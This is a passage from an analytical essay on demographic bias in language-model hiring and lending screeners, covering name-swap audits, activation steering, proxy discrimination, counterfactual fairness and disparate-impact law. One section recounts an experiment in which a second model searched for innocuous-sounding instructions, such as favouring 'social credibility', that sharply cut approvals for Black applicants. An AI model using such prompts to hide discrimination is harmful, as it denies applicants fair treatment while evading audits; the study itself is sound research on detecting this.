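The preference for Black and female candidates seems to arise mostly in alignment, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and norms. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models assess candidates for 177 American occupations, using profiles that stated race, gender and disability outright. The aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In earlier field experiments, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses and disabled candidates 41% fewer.

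Ten of the models were available in both unaligned and aligned versions. In these pairs, alignment increased women's advantage by 396% and Black candidates' advantage by 413%, and worsened the disability penalty by 152%. The percentages are large partly because the starting effects were small; women's advantage grew from roughly 3% to 13%. The unaligned models also barely responded to qualifications, so their demographic effects may have been small only because they weren't really assessing anyone.

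An edit for race and gender would leave the disability penalty in place. A swap test also suits disability less well. Wang and colleagues note that the Americans with Disabilities Act emphasizes reasonable accommodation rather than merely identical treatment, so an employer could treat a disabled applicant like everyone else and still owe that applicant an accommodation.

### Averages and individuals

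Most audits report an average swap gap, but *Bostock* is about individuals, and a name can change individual answers even when the average gap is near zero. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's callback rates under White and Black names differed by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from zero. But the model gave a callback to only the White name in 871 of the 24,024 pairs, and to only the Black name in 904. The name changed the answer in 7.4% of pairs, and the changes almost cancelled out. For GPT-oss-120b, an open model, the share calculated from Gao and colleagues' counts is 11.7%, with an average gap of 0.16 points.

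Many of these flips may have nothing to do with race. If a model is close to the line between yes and no, any small change in wording can flip the answer, including a change from one White name to another. An auditor could measure how often this happens by swapping names within a racial group, and only flips above that rate would point to race.

Effects that depend on race can also cancel out. Suppose an edited model favored A names by 10 points on résumés with an unbroken work history, and B names by 10 points on the rest. The pool contains 1,000 résumés of each kind, so the average swap gap would be zero even though the name affected every applicant. Similarly, the company in *Phillips* favored women overall but turned away those with young children.

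Wang and colleagues found a similar but milder pattern. The aligned models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills, but imposed an extra penalty on all three groups when a profile listed no work experience, so the swap gap depended on the rest of the profile. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which covers nearly a million model-written summaries of 1,073 résumés, reports rare but consequential effects of names that smaller studies may miss.

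A better audit would report both the average gap and how often the answer changes. Nguyen and Tan's bias score comes close, because it measures the spread for each set of qualifications before averaging, so flips in opposite directions add up instead of canceling out. The score would need the same within-group comparison to separate the effect of race from noise.

### Whether a name stands for race

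A name swap should change only the applicant's apparent race, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". Names also suggest social class, age and nationality. Other cues for race have different associations. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways, and even the direction of the measured bias could depend on the cue. This may be one reason why Wang and colleagues found clear effects with stated traits while Vohra and Ravikiran found none with names, though the models and tasks also differed.

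A better choice of names could reduce this problem, but Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, raises a philosophical objection that would apply even to a perfect cue. She argues that the model behind such tests is wrong. The title alludes to a comedy sketch in which Murphy goes around New York made up as a white man and finds that everyone treats him better. The sketch rests on the same assumption as the audits, that we can change only a person's race and measure the difference.

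According to Kohler-Hausmann, most earlier critics objected that nobody can manipulate a person's race. She argues instead that social meanings and practices make up the category of race, so we could not switch it while holding all of them fixed. She also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an act, as "cruel" does. On her view, whether an act is discriminatory depends on what the categories are and what is fair given what they are, and a counterfactual comparison cannot tell us either.

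In *Bostock*, the Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. One could also compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the same employer would have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but they give opposite answers, and choosing between them requires a view about what an employer may hold against people. Auditors face a similar choice when a résumé lists membership in an association of Black engineers, because they must decide whether the White version should list it too. An auditor who changes only the name has in effect decided that the membership is part of the qualifications.

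The usual reply is that neither the law nor the audit needs a theory of race. This view defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equates that with disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) criticize the view but describe it as the predominant one in causal inference research. An employer who sees the name Lakisha perceives a Black applicant, and a researcher can change that perception by changing the name. If the same record gets an interview under the name Emily but not under Lakisha, the applicant has a strong case, whatever race is.

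This reply works well when an audit finds a gap, because its only moral premise is that a name should not count in hiring, which almost nobody disputes. It works less well when the gap is zero, because the result covers only this cue, and the model may still react to race when other cues signal it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that such studies could be used in court to discredit claims of discrimination as well as to establish them. Using them to discredit claims is riskier, for the reason above.

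If a direction in a language model's activations encodes the applicant's apparent race, a developer can set that component to a fixed value, whichever cue produced it. This would edit perceived race itself, which is not possible with a human employer. Karvonen and Marks' success with college affiliations, discussed in the next section, suggests that this sometimes works, but Nguyen and Tan's failure with bulleted lists suggests that a model may not store race in the same place for every prompt.

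### Dependence inside models with equal outputs

A model can produce equal outputs and still carry information about race that could affect its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its answers differed in 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other, and its confidence was nearly equal for the two groups. The average difference between its activations for White and Black names grew to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then shrank to about 8 in the last.

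Adding forty times this difference to the middle-layer activations for 32 approved applicants with White names turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing the activations for denied Black applicants in the opposite direction had far less effect.

This shows only that the information can change a decision. A real name shifts the activations by about the average difference, and at that size the approval rates were equal. Tripathy and Buckmann also ran a placebo test with vectors computed from two sets of White names, or two sets of Black names. These vectors flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, so the same multiple shifted the activations less.

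Their experiment with prompts is more worrying for an employer. They had a second language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names while leaving approvals for White names roughly unchanged. None of the four best instructions mentioned race. One was to favor applicants whose presentation, including their name and region, reflected "social credibility". Given that instruction, the underwriting model approved 37.6% of new applications with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. The weakest of the four produced a gap of 1.8 points. These instructions came from a deliberate attack, but an employer could write something similar about "fit" without meaning harm.

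Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how demographics could affect hiring decisions. They computed a direction from statements by experts and novices, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and used the component along it as the model's estimate of a person's expertise. When users asked career questions, stating their race or gender changed this estimate but hardly changed the reading level of the answers. In a hiring task adapted from Karvonen and Marks, adding the direction raised Gemma-2-2B's acceptance rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. So demographics can affect the estimate, and the estimate can affect hiring. But Fuentes and Mueller chose the steering strength themselves, and the shift that a name causes may be too small to change any decision.

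Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, address the problem of strength by scaling the vector to a range the model itself produces. They remove explicit markers of the trait from the input, move the activation to a neutral point, then push it in either direction. They tested this on simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The model's predictions depended substantially on protected traits, even where ordinary tests on the text showed little or no bias.

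This is better evidence of actual dependence, but some of the measured dependence may be on stereotyped associations. Cyberey and colleagues compute a gender vector from texts that contain stereotyped traits and occupations as well as pronouns, so the vector can carry more than the cue, for the reason given in the previous section. However, they report that steering had little effect on other variables relevant to the task.

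Title VII forbids acting because of race, but it does not require ignorance of race. A recruiter who notices that an applicant is Black and gives this no weight has not treated anyone differently. The same should hold for a model whose activations reveal an applicant's race but whose scores would be the same without that information.

Race can also affect the score without changing the decision. In the example pool, this happens if the employer uses the unedited model with a cut-off of 0.50. Each B name still lowers the score by 10 points, but no applicant could show that a different name would have led to an interview, so the but-for test is not met. An applicant might still argue that race was a motivating factor because it entered every score, though only an audit of the scores would show that it did.

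Information that doesn't affect the model's output now may also begin to affect it under another prompt, as it did when Tripathy and Buckmann changed the instructions. Nobody has suffered disparate treatment until that happens, so the hidden information is better described as a risk than as a wrong. The employer can manage this risk by repeating the swap test, on scores as well as decisions, whenever the prompt, the model or the job posting changes.

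## Proxy discrimination and effects that run through other features

Once the edit has removed the effect of names, the employer in the example pool still interviews 55% of group A and 35% of group B. The remaining 20-point gap comes entirely from work history. A critic might call this proxy discrimination. Lawyers and computer scientists use that term for at least three different things, and whether the critic is right depends on which one they mean.

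### What counts as proxy discrimination

In the oldest sense of proxy discrimination, a firm deliberately uses a stand-in for a protected trait. When mid-twentieth-century American laws barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods instead, a practice called redlining. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, class this as disparate treatment because the firm used the neighborhood to do what the law forbade it to do openly. They illustrate the role of intent with *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about a worker fired because his pension was close to vesting. The Court held that length of service is distinct from age, though correlated with it, so the worker's age discrimination claim could not rest on the pension alone. The case would have been different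 if the employer had targeted people with a certain pension status because it assumed they were older. By the same reasoning, an employer that rejects applicants with career gaps in order to hire fewer women is treating women differently, regardless of how its software treats names.

Prince and Schwarcz are more concerned with firms that have no such aim. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so, even if the firm doesn't know this. They imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so the insurer is discriminating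 by proxy on genetic information. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already took race into account.

This suggests adding the protected trait to the model to test whether the feature still predicts the outcome. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) restates the idea in causal terms. The proxy is correlated with the outcome because the protected trait affects the outcome, possibly through another variable that the model lacks.

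Work history in the pool passes the test. In each group, 70% of applicants with an unbroken history suit the job, compared with 20% of the rest, so the feature predicts suitability equally well once we know the group. Membership in a social club would fail the test if 100 applicants from group B and none from group A listed the club, and members were otherwise typical of group B. Then 35 of the 100 members would suit the job, compared with 865 of the other 1,900 applicants, or about 46%. A model trained to predict suitability from club membership alone would score members more than 10 points lower, even though they are exactly as suitable as the rest of group B, because membership identifies people in that group.

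If the model also sees work histories, there is no longer a reason to mark the club down. Among members with an unbroken history, 70% suit the job, the same as for anyone else. Prince and Schwarcz call a trait like this "indirectly predictive" because it only stands in for something an employer could measure, and they note that more data can reduce this kind of proxy discrimination. More data doesn't help when the trait carries information that nothing else captures directly, as genetic test results do for an insurer. If the insurer hides the trait and its obvious stand-ins from a model trained to predict claims, the model will find less obvious ones, such as spending or viewing habits.

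In the loosest usage, a proxy is any feature correlated with the trait. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of writers who call zip code a proxy for race simply because American cities are segregated. Work history is a proxy in this sense, because 70% of the applicants with an unbroken history belong to group A. But so many features are correlated with race or sex to some degree that an auditor could go "proxy fishing", as Tschantz puts it, and challenge almost any of them.

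Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" has no single clear definition and covers a cluster of related concerns. He distinguishes whether a feature could reveal a protected trait, whether the model uses the feature, and whether it uses the feature *because* the feature reveals the trait. Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires the last of these. It also matters most for an edit, since editing the model's representation of race can only change what the model does with race.

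### Direct, indirect and total effects

Researchers often draw these relationships as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. The diagram for the pool has two routes from an applicant's group to the score.

```
group ------------------------> score
group ----> work history -----> score
```

The top route is the direct effect, which in the pool runs through the name. The bottom route is the indirect effect. To define them exactly, write S(g, h) for the score of a résumé with a name from group g and a history h, and H(g) for the history that the applicant would have had as a member of group g. Averaging over applicants,

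total effect = S(A, H(A)) − S(B, H(B))

direct effect = S(A, H(B)) − S(B, H(B))

indirect effect = S(A, H(A)) − S(A, H(B))

The direct effect is the change in score when the group changes from B to A but the history stays as it would be for B. The indirect effect is the further change when the history also becomes what it would be for A. The two always add up to the total effect, even if the score isn't linear. For the unedited model, the direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20, for a total of 0.30. The edit reduces the direct effect to 0 and leaves the indirect effect at 0.20, so the total falls to 0.20.

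These are the same numbers as in the earlier split of the gap in group means, but reading them causally also requires assuming that belonging to group B changes people's careers, for example because women more often leave work to look after relatives. If group B instead contains more young people, and young people have more career gaps, then age explains the difference in histories. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, call this a spurious effect and measure it separately.

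They also let the user choose which effects to remove. In their main example, an analyst has a language model write fictional profiles of job applicants, giving it each person's sex and age. The analyst wants sex to have no direct effect on salary but accepts differences that arise through education, which corresponds to what lawyers call business necessity. Their method adjusts real population data to remove the unwanted effects, samples a profile from the adjusted data, and instructs the model to write a story around it. It does not change the model's activations. When they removed every effect, the remaining gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. Part of the gap remained when they allowed the effect through education, as the analyst had chosen. The method requires representative population data and a credible causal diagram.

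### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known definition that covers the indirect route comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For a person with group g and other features x, they require that

P(Ŷ = y, had the group been g | x, g) = P(Ŷ = y, had the group been g′ | x, g)

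for every prediction y and every other group g′. The condition after the bar describes the person as they actually are. When we imagine a different group, everything that the group affects must change with it, and everything else stays the same.

We can compute this in three steps, using an applicant from group B with a career gap as an example. We assume that luck, health and everything else that shapes a career amount to a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People in group A have an unbroken history if their number is below 0.7, and people in group B if theirs is below 0.3, which matches the shares in the pool.

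1. Infer what we can about the applicant. A member of group B with a gap must have a number between 0.3 and 1.
2. Change the group to A, which raises the threshold to 0.7.
3. Work out the new history. The applicant's number is below 0.7 with a probability of 0.4/0.7, or about 57%.

The edited model gives this applicant a score of 0.20. As a member of group A, the same applicant would have had a 57% chance of an unbroken history, and therefore of scoring 0.70, so the expected score would have been about 0.49. The edited model is therefore not counterfactually fair. A name swap would not reveal this because it measures only the direct effect of the name. It leaves the gap on the résumé, so the model gives 0.20 both times.

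Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that the protected trait does not affect. Nothing on the pool's résumés qualifies, so a counterfactually fair score would have to estimate the hidden number. An A applicant with a gap has a number above 0.7, while a B applicant with a gap could have one as low as 0.3. Low numbers are better, so the same gap counts more heavily against the A applicant. Two people with identical work histories would get different scores because of their groups, and a paired audit would find a swap gap. In this pool, a model that uses work history can pass the name test or be counterfactually fair, but not both.

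Kusner and colleagues also show that ignoring a trait can create unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car color alone overcharges people of that race. If it uses both color and race in a linear model, the race term cancels the part of the color preference that has nothing to do with driving, and the result is counterfactually fair. Erasing race from a model's activations could in principle cause the same unfairness, if the model had been using race to correct how it uses another feature. The hiring audits give no sign that screeners use race this way.

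Language model researchers often use "counterfactual fairness" more loosely, to mean that a model gives the same output for two versions of a text. Parziale and colleagues' definition, quoted in the first section, is an example. A model can satisfy this definition by ignoring names and still fall far short of Kusner and colleagues' definition.

### Pairs that change more than race

If a name swap captures only the direct effect, a developer might build the contrast set from pairs in which the features that depend on the protected trait change too. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran tried this in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. They used TabPFN, which has the same basic architecture as a language model but makes predictions from tables, and treated race as the protected trait. On data from 1,686 children under two, the model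 predicted urinary tract infections, to help doctors decide which children need a catheter for a urine test. On the COMPAS dataset, which has records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, it predicted whether they would reoffend within two years.

They made two sets of pairs. For the first, they flipped only the race entry. For the second, they asked a small language model what the record would have looked like had the person's race been different, and told it to change only features that race could plausibly affect. They then estimated a causal structure from the data and discarded pairs that violated it, which left 271 pairs for the infection data and 2,853 for COMPAS.

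For each set, they computed a steering vector at layer 10 of 12 and added it at a strength of 75. They tested each vector on both datasets, giving eight settings. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The total effect here is the average absolute difference between the model's predicted probabilities for a record and for its counterfactual.

| Source of the vector | Total effect, infections | Accuracy, infections | Total effect, COMPAS | Accuracy, COMPAS |
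|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection data, race flipped | −15.4 | −5.5 | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS, race flipped | −12.5 | −1.0 (not significant) | +16.5 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| Infection data, dependent features also changed | −2.1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, dependent features also changed | −8.8 | 0 | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |

The total effect fell in seven of the eight settings, including all four in which the vector came from the other dataset. The vectors from flipped pairs reduced both the effect and accuracy more than those from the other method. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a flip creates unrealistic records, so part of the vector reflects that lack of realism instead of race. They add that the two methods differ in sample size and filtering.

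The exception was the vector from flipped COMPAS pairs when tested on COMPAS itself. The total effect fell slightly as steering strength increased to about 40, then rose, ending 16.5 points higher than without steering. Anderson and colleagues suspect the cause is the other features, which are highly correlated with race but did not change in the flip.

They report that the reductions were mostly in the direct effect, while the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several settings. They interpret this as good evidence that steering leaves the influence of proxies unchanged. The result is compatible with that interpretation but doesn't establish it, because their formulas define the two effects by whether the influence of race passes through the activations at layer 10, not by whether it passes through features such as prior offenses. Moreover, no feature except race changes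 in the flipped pairs, so even the "total" effect there is a direct effect in the sense defined above.

How the steering worked is also unclear, since adding the same vector to every record can narrow a gap only through the later, nonlinear steps. Strong steering may move all the predictions toward the same value, which would shrink every difference between records, including differences unrelated to race.

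### College affiliations and inferred race

The college test by Karvonen and Marks suggests the opposite, because an edit computed without any college names still affected a proxy. They added alumni networks to anonymous résumés. Each historically Black college was paired with a mostly White college of broadly comparable standing in the same city, Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta.

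With Meta's company description in the prompt, the open models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse despite the instructions against bias. A second test used names to signal race and instructed the models to be highly selective. The gaps in the two tests reached 7.6 points, and the edit typically reduced them to below 2.5 points.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige, region and field of study. They consider the edit's success their best evidence that race was responsible. If the models had favored Howard for its computer science department, neutralizing a race direction from an unrelated set of scenarios should have made little difference. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the direction contains race and little else. A direction that also contained some of the models' other associations with Black colleges would have produced the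 same result.

The two experiments are compatible because a feature can affect the score in two ways. A model may infer from "Morehouse" that the applicant is Black and adjust the score for that reason. An edit that fixes the race component blocks this effect, whether the inference came from a name or a college. The feature may also affect the score without involving the race component, and the edit leaves that effect in place.

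### What remains of a proxy after an edit

Suppose that a language model lowers an applicant's score by 0.10 when the résumé lists the social club from group B. Of this, 0.06 arises because the model takes the club as a sign that the applicant belongs to group B. The other 0.04 has some other source, perhaps that the model's training text seldom mentions the club alongside successful careers. (These figures are invented too.)

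| Effect of the club line on the score | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Through inferred group | −0.06 | 0 |
| By other routes | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Interviews lost by the 100 members | 10 | 4 |

A name swap would never show the remaining 0.04, because both versions of the résumé list the club and so lose the same amount. To find the loss, an auditor has to change the club line, as Karvonen and Marks did with colleges. Replacing the club with a similar one that has a different membership is better than deleting it, because deletion also removes evidence that the applicant has interests outside work. The test should also use résumés without names. If a name has already revealed the applicant's group, the club adds little to the inference, and the test will underestimate the 0.06.

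Real résumés contain many such lines. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) studies bias in screening anonymized résumés that signal a person's background through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Details that suggest a Tamil woman include Bharatanatyam dance, singing at temple prayer sessions and flower garland making, while other profiles list rugby or ice hockey. An employer could hardly test every such line, and some may affect the outcome only in combination.

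The remaining 0.04 may still count as proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. If the training text describes the club negatively because of its members' race, then the model's negative association with the club stems from race, even if the model no longer infers anyone's race from a résumé. Editing the race component does not remove that association, which the model already learned in training.

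Prince and Schwarcz describe a statistical remedy, developed by the economists Pope and Sydnor, that does address what a model has learned. The developer first trains the model with the protected trait included, so that the weights on the other features reflect only what they predict independently of that trait. In the pool, the weight on club membership would then be zero, because members are as suitable as the rest of group B. The developer then sets the trait to its population average for every applicant, so that nobody's own group affects the prediction.

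Affine concept editing resembles the second of these steps, except that its usual target is the midpoint between the two groups. The midpoint equals the population average when the groups are the same size, as they are in the pool. If group A made up 80% of applicants, the average of the earlier values of 9 and 7 would be 8.6 instead of 8. Using that average as the target might change how many people the model recommends, but it would not change the swap gap. The edit has no counterpart to the first step, so it doesn't change the weights the model learned for clubs, colleges and hobbies, including any part of those weights that reflects race.

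Retraining a large language model in this way would be much harder than refitting a regression, and Prince and Schwarcz list problems even for ordinary models. The firm must collect data on protected traits and measure how well those traits predict the outcome, which might tempt it to discriminate deliberately. They also discuss a simpler rule, under which a firm must offer a plausible causal story for the features its model relies on most. A life insurer could give one for stained teeth, which suggest smoking, but not for a hairstyle, and an employer would struggle to give one for the club.

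### Dialect

Dialect is a harder case than a college or a club because it appears in everything a person writes, including a cover letter or an answer to a screening question. African American English has its own consistent grammar, and more than 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). A model may take the dialect as a sign of race. It may also treat the sentences as bad English without inferring anything about the writer.

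In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The two tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English and the other in Standard American English. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the standard version better ratings on nearly every trait, with mostly small to moderate differences. The differences grew when the models rated both tweets together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size rose by 52%. In hiring, an employer may want candidates ranked against each other, so an audit that scores one application at a time could understate the bias.

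These results are the opposite of what most recent hiring audits found, where models that show a gap tend to favor Black names. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. But if a model favors applicants it takes to be Black and also marks down their dialect, a race edit could increase their net penalty. Suppose the dialect itself lowers a score by 0.08 and the inference that the applicant is Black raises it by 0.03, for a net penalty of 0.05. An edit that neutralizes inferred race removes the 0.03 increase, so the swap gap falls to zero but the net penalty rises to 0.08.

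Earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues gives some reason to expect that prejudice against the dialect and open racial bias work through separate routes. According to Kondapally and colleagues, it showed that training with human feedback reduces open racial bias but does little to reduce prejudice against the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues, however, found that open bias remains too, because the differences grew further in two of the three models when a prompt with both tweets named the dialect of each. Neither finding shows how much of the penalty depends on the model inferring race. A direct test would apply an edit computed from names to the paired tweets and measure the remaining penalty, which neither of the 2026 dialect studies did.

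*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* instead builds the contrast set from dialect itself, using 7,000 pairs of tweets and their standard translations. The researchers averaged the differences in activations and added the resulting vector at the four layers that most affected the model's preference between dialects. Before steering, all six models tested assigned higher probability to standard continuations, even after text in African American English. In a multiple-choice test, steering made the models continue such text in the same dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often, bringing the rate to between 50% and 66%. Steering did better than prompting or fine-tuning.

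A screener needs to reach the same judgment whichever dialect an applicant uses, but it doesn't need to write in that dialect. The closest evidence is a test in which the models labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Steering raised the rate at which both dialect versions of a tweet got the same label by 4 to 14 percentage points, but the rate never exceeded 86%, so at least 14% of pairs still got different labels.

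Fine-tuning has also had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to rate the African American English version of a tweet the same as it had rated the standard version. This narrowed the gap in ratings for some traits and widened it for others, and the improvements were less reliable when the model compared two tweets directly.

An edit built from dialect pairs would at least target the whole effect of dialect, including any part that doesn't run through inferred race. It would also remove any credit for writing standard English, which an employer could perhaps defend as a qualification for a copy editor but probably not for a warehouse worker. Whether the job justifies using a feature can't be determined from the activations, so the employer has to decide. The same applies to work history, which still contributes 20 points in the pool.

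## Disparate impact and selection rates in a real pool

After the swapped-name edit, the employer interviews 55% of group A and 35% of group B in the example pool, because its model favors applicants with an unbroken work history. Under disparate-impact law, whether a neutral practice like this is legal depends first on how much less often it selects one group, and then on whether the job justifies it.

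### The legal doctrine

The disparate impact doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for many jobs at a generating plant, and these requirements kept out far more Black workers than White ones. Neither requirement measured the ability to learn a particular job. The Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended. An employer can keep such a practice only if business necessity justifies it.

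In 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win. Its decision in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*, about jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, required employers only to produce evidence of a business justification, and workers then had to persuade the judge that the justification failed. Congress put that burden of proof back on employers when it amended Title VII in 1991. A case now has three stages, which the Court set out in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009.

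1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by demonstrating that it is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs.

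In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) reduces this to whether any given screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons nobody can adequately explain. An employer that can't explain a rejection will struggle to show that the reason relates to the job.

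The employer in the pool is better placed because it knows its edited model relies on work history. It has a good defense if work history predicts suitability as well as we assume in the pool, though a real employer would need evidence of that. A plaintiff could still propose an alternative, such as asking applicants about career gaps and disregarding those due to illness or caregiving.

Employers and regulators often use the four-fifths rule, which flags an adverse-impact ratio below 0.80, to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter. The rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection that the EEOC and other agencies issued in 1978 (Constangy, *The Big Ten*). The guidelines also set out how employers can demonstrate that a procedure with an adverse impact is job-related (National Law Review). The EEOC is preparing to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To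 Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, though this would not repeal the statute.

The rule is only a rough guide, especially when few people apply. If 20 people apply from each group and the employer interviews 11 from A and 7 from B, the ratio is 0.64. Moving two interviews from A to B would make it 1.00. A low ratio also doesn't establish a violation by itself. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a similar ratio for each race and gender category, but Gaebler and colleagues point out that the ordinance doesn't require them to act on a disparity. They also report that only 19 audits appeared in the ordinance's first six months.

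### Demographic parity

Computer scientists who study group fairness often test a different condition, demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates:

P(interview | group A) = P(interview | group B)

Demographic parity requires an adverse-impact ratio of exactly 1. It has no counterpart to the employer's defense in disparate-impact law, though researchers sometimes treat it as the mathematical version of that law. The employer in the pool has a ratio of 0.64, so it violates parity even if work history predicts performance very well. Under Title VII, the same ratio could be lawful or unlawful, depending on whether the job needs an unbroken work history.

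Under *Griggs*, the statute does not require equal selection rates. The Court wrote that Congress did not intend to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that the law forbids discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority. Congress required the removal of artificial and unnecessary barriers.

### The ratio in a matched audit

A paired audit can produce an adverse-impact ratio, but for a pool of hypothetical applicants. Suppose an auditor submits all 2,000 résumés in the pool twice, once under an A name and once under a B name. Half of the résumés under each kind of name now have an unbroken history. The unedited model interviews 50% of those with A names (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) and 40% of those with B names (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.15).

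The audit's ratio is therefore 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule, while the ratio for the real groups is 0.50. After the swapped-name edit, the audit's ratio rises to 1.00 and the real groups' ratio to 0.64. The ratios differ because the audit gives both groups the same qualifications, which removes the difference in work histories that the employer would have to justify under disparate-impact law.

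Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, extend the objection to chatbots. Swap tests assume that people from different groups send the same prompts, but they may ask about different things. To test models on different prompts, the team took 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields and treated the fields as occupational groups. Eight reward models (models that score replies during a chatbot's training) rated each abstract as a reply to a request to write one. Each model's average scores differed significantly across fields, with differences between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. Calling this unfair requires assuming that the abstracts are equally good in every field. A hiring audit that compares raw selection rates has the same problem, because either a biased model or a real difference in qualifications could make the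 rates unequal.

### Equal rates and unequal treatment

A developer who wants equal interview rates could erase all linear information about the group, as LEACE does. To cancel the 20 points that come from work history, the weight on the name has to move from 0.10 to −0.20, as in the earlier calculation. LEACE leaves the overall average unchanged, so the constant rises from 0.15 to 0.30:

score = 0.30 − 0.20z + 0.50x

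Here z is 1 for an A name and x is 1 for an unbroken history, and both are otherwise 0. Applicants from group A now score 0.60 with an unbroken history and 0.10 without one, while applicants from group B score 0.80 and 0.30. Both groups have an interview rate of 45%. In effect, the edited model scores each history relative to the average for the applicant's own group. An unbroken history is further above average in group B, where 30% have one, than in group A, where 70% do.

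But putting a B name on a résumé from group A now raises its score by 20 points. About 200 of group A's 550 rejections depend on the name, compared with 100 of group B's 700 under the unedited model. The employer has equalized selection rates by reintroducing disparate treatment, this time against group A and on a larger scale.

It could also raise the ratio without using names. Suppose it starts from the swapped-name edit, cuts the weight on work history from 0.50 to 0.25 and keeps the same number of interviews. Applicants in both groups then score 0.575 with an unbroken history and 0.325 without one, and the two groups' interview rates become 50% and 40%. The table compares the four models, each of which interviews 900 people.

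| Model | Rate, group A | Rate, group B | Adverse-impact ratio | Swap gap | Suitable people interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 10 points in favor of A | 540 |
| Swapped-name edit | 55% | 35% | 0.64 | 0 | 530 |
| Swapped-name edit, half the weight on work history | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 0 | 468 |
| All linear group information erased | 45% | 45% | 1.00 | 20 points in favor of B | 510 |

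Halving the weight satisfies the four-fifths rule with no swap gap, but the employer interviews about 62 fewer suitable people than with the swapped-name edit alone. A court would have to decide whether such an alternative still serves the employer's legitimate needs. Full erasure loses only 20 suitable people and equalizes the rates completely, because it still makes full use of work history within each group. An employer that looked only at the ratio and the quality of its interviewees would therefore prefer the model that treats people differently by name. (The unedited model does slightly better than the swapped-name edit because its bonus for A names goes mostly to people with unbroken histories.)

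### When removing a bias lowers the ratio

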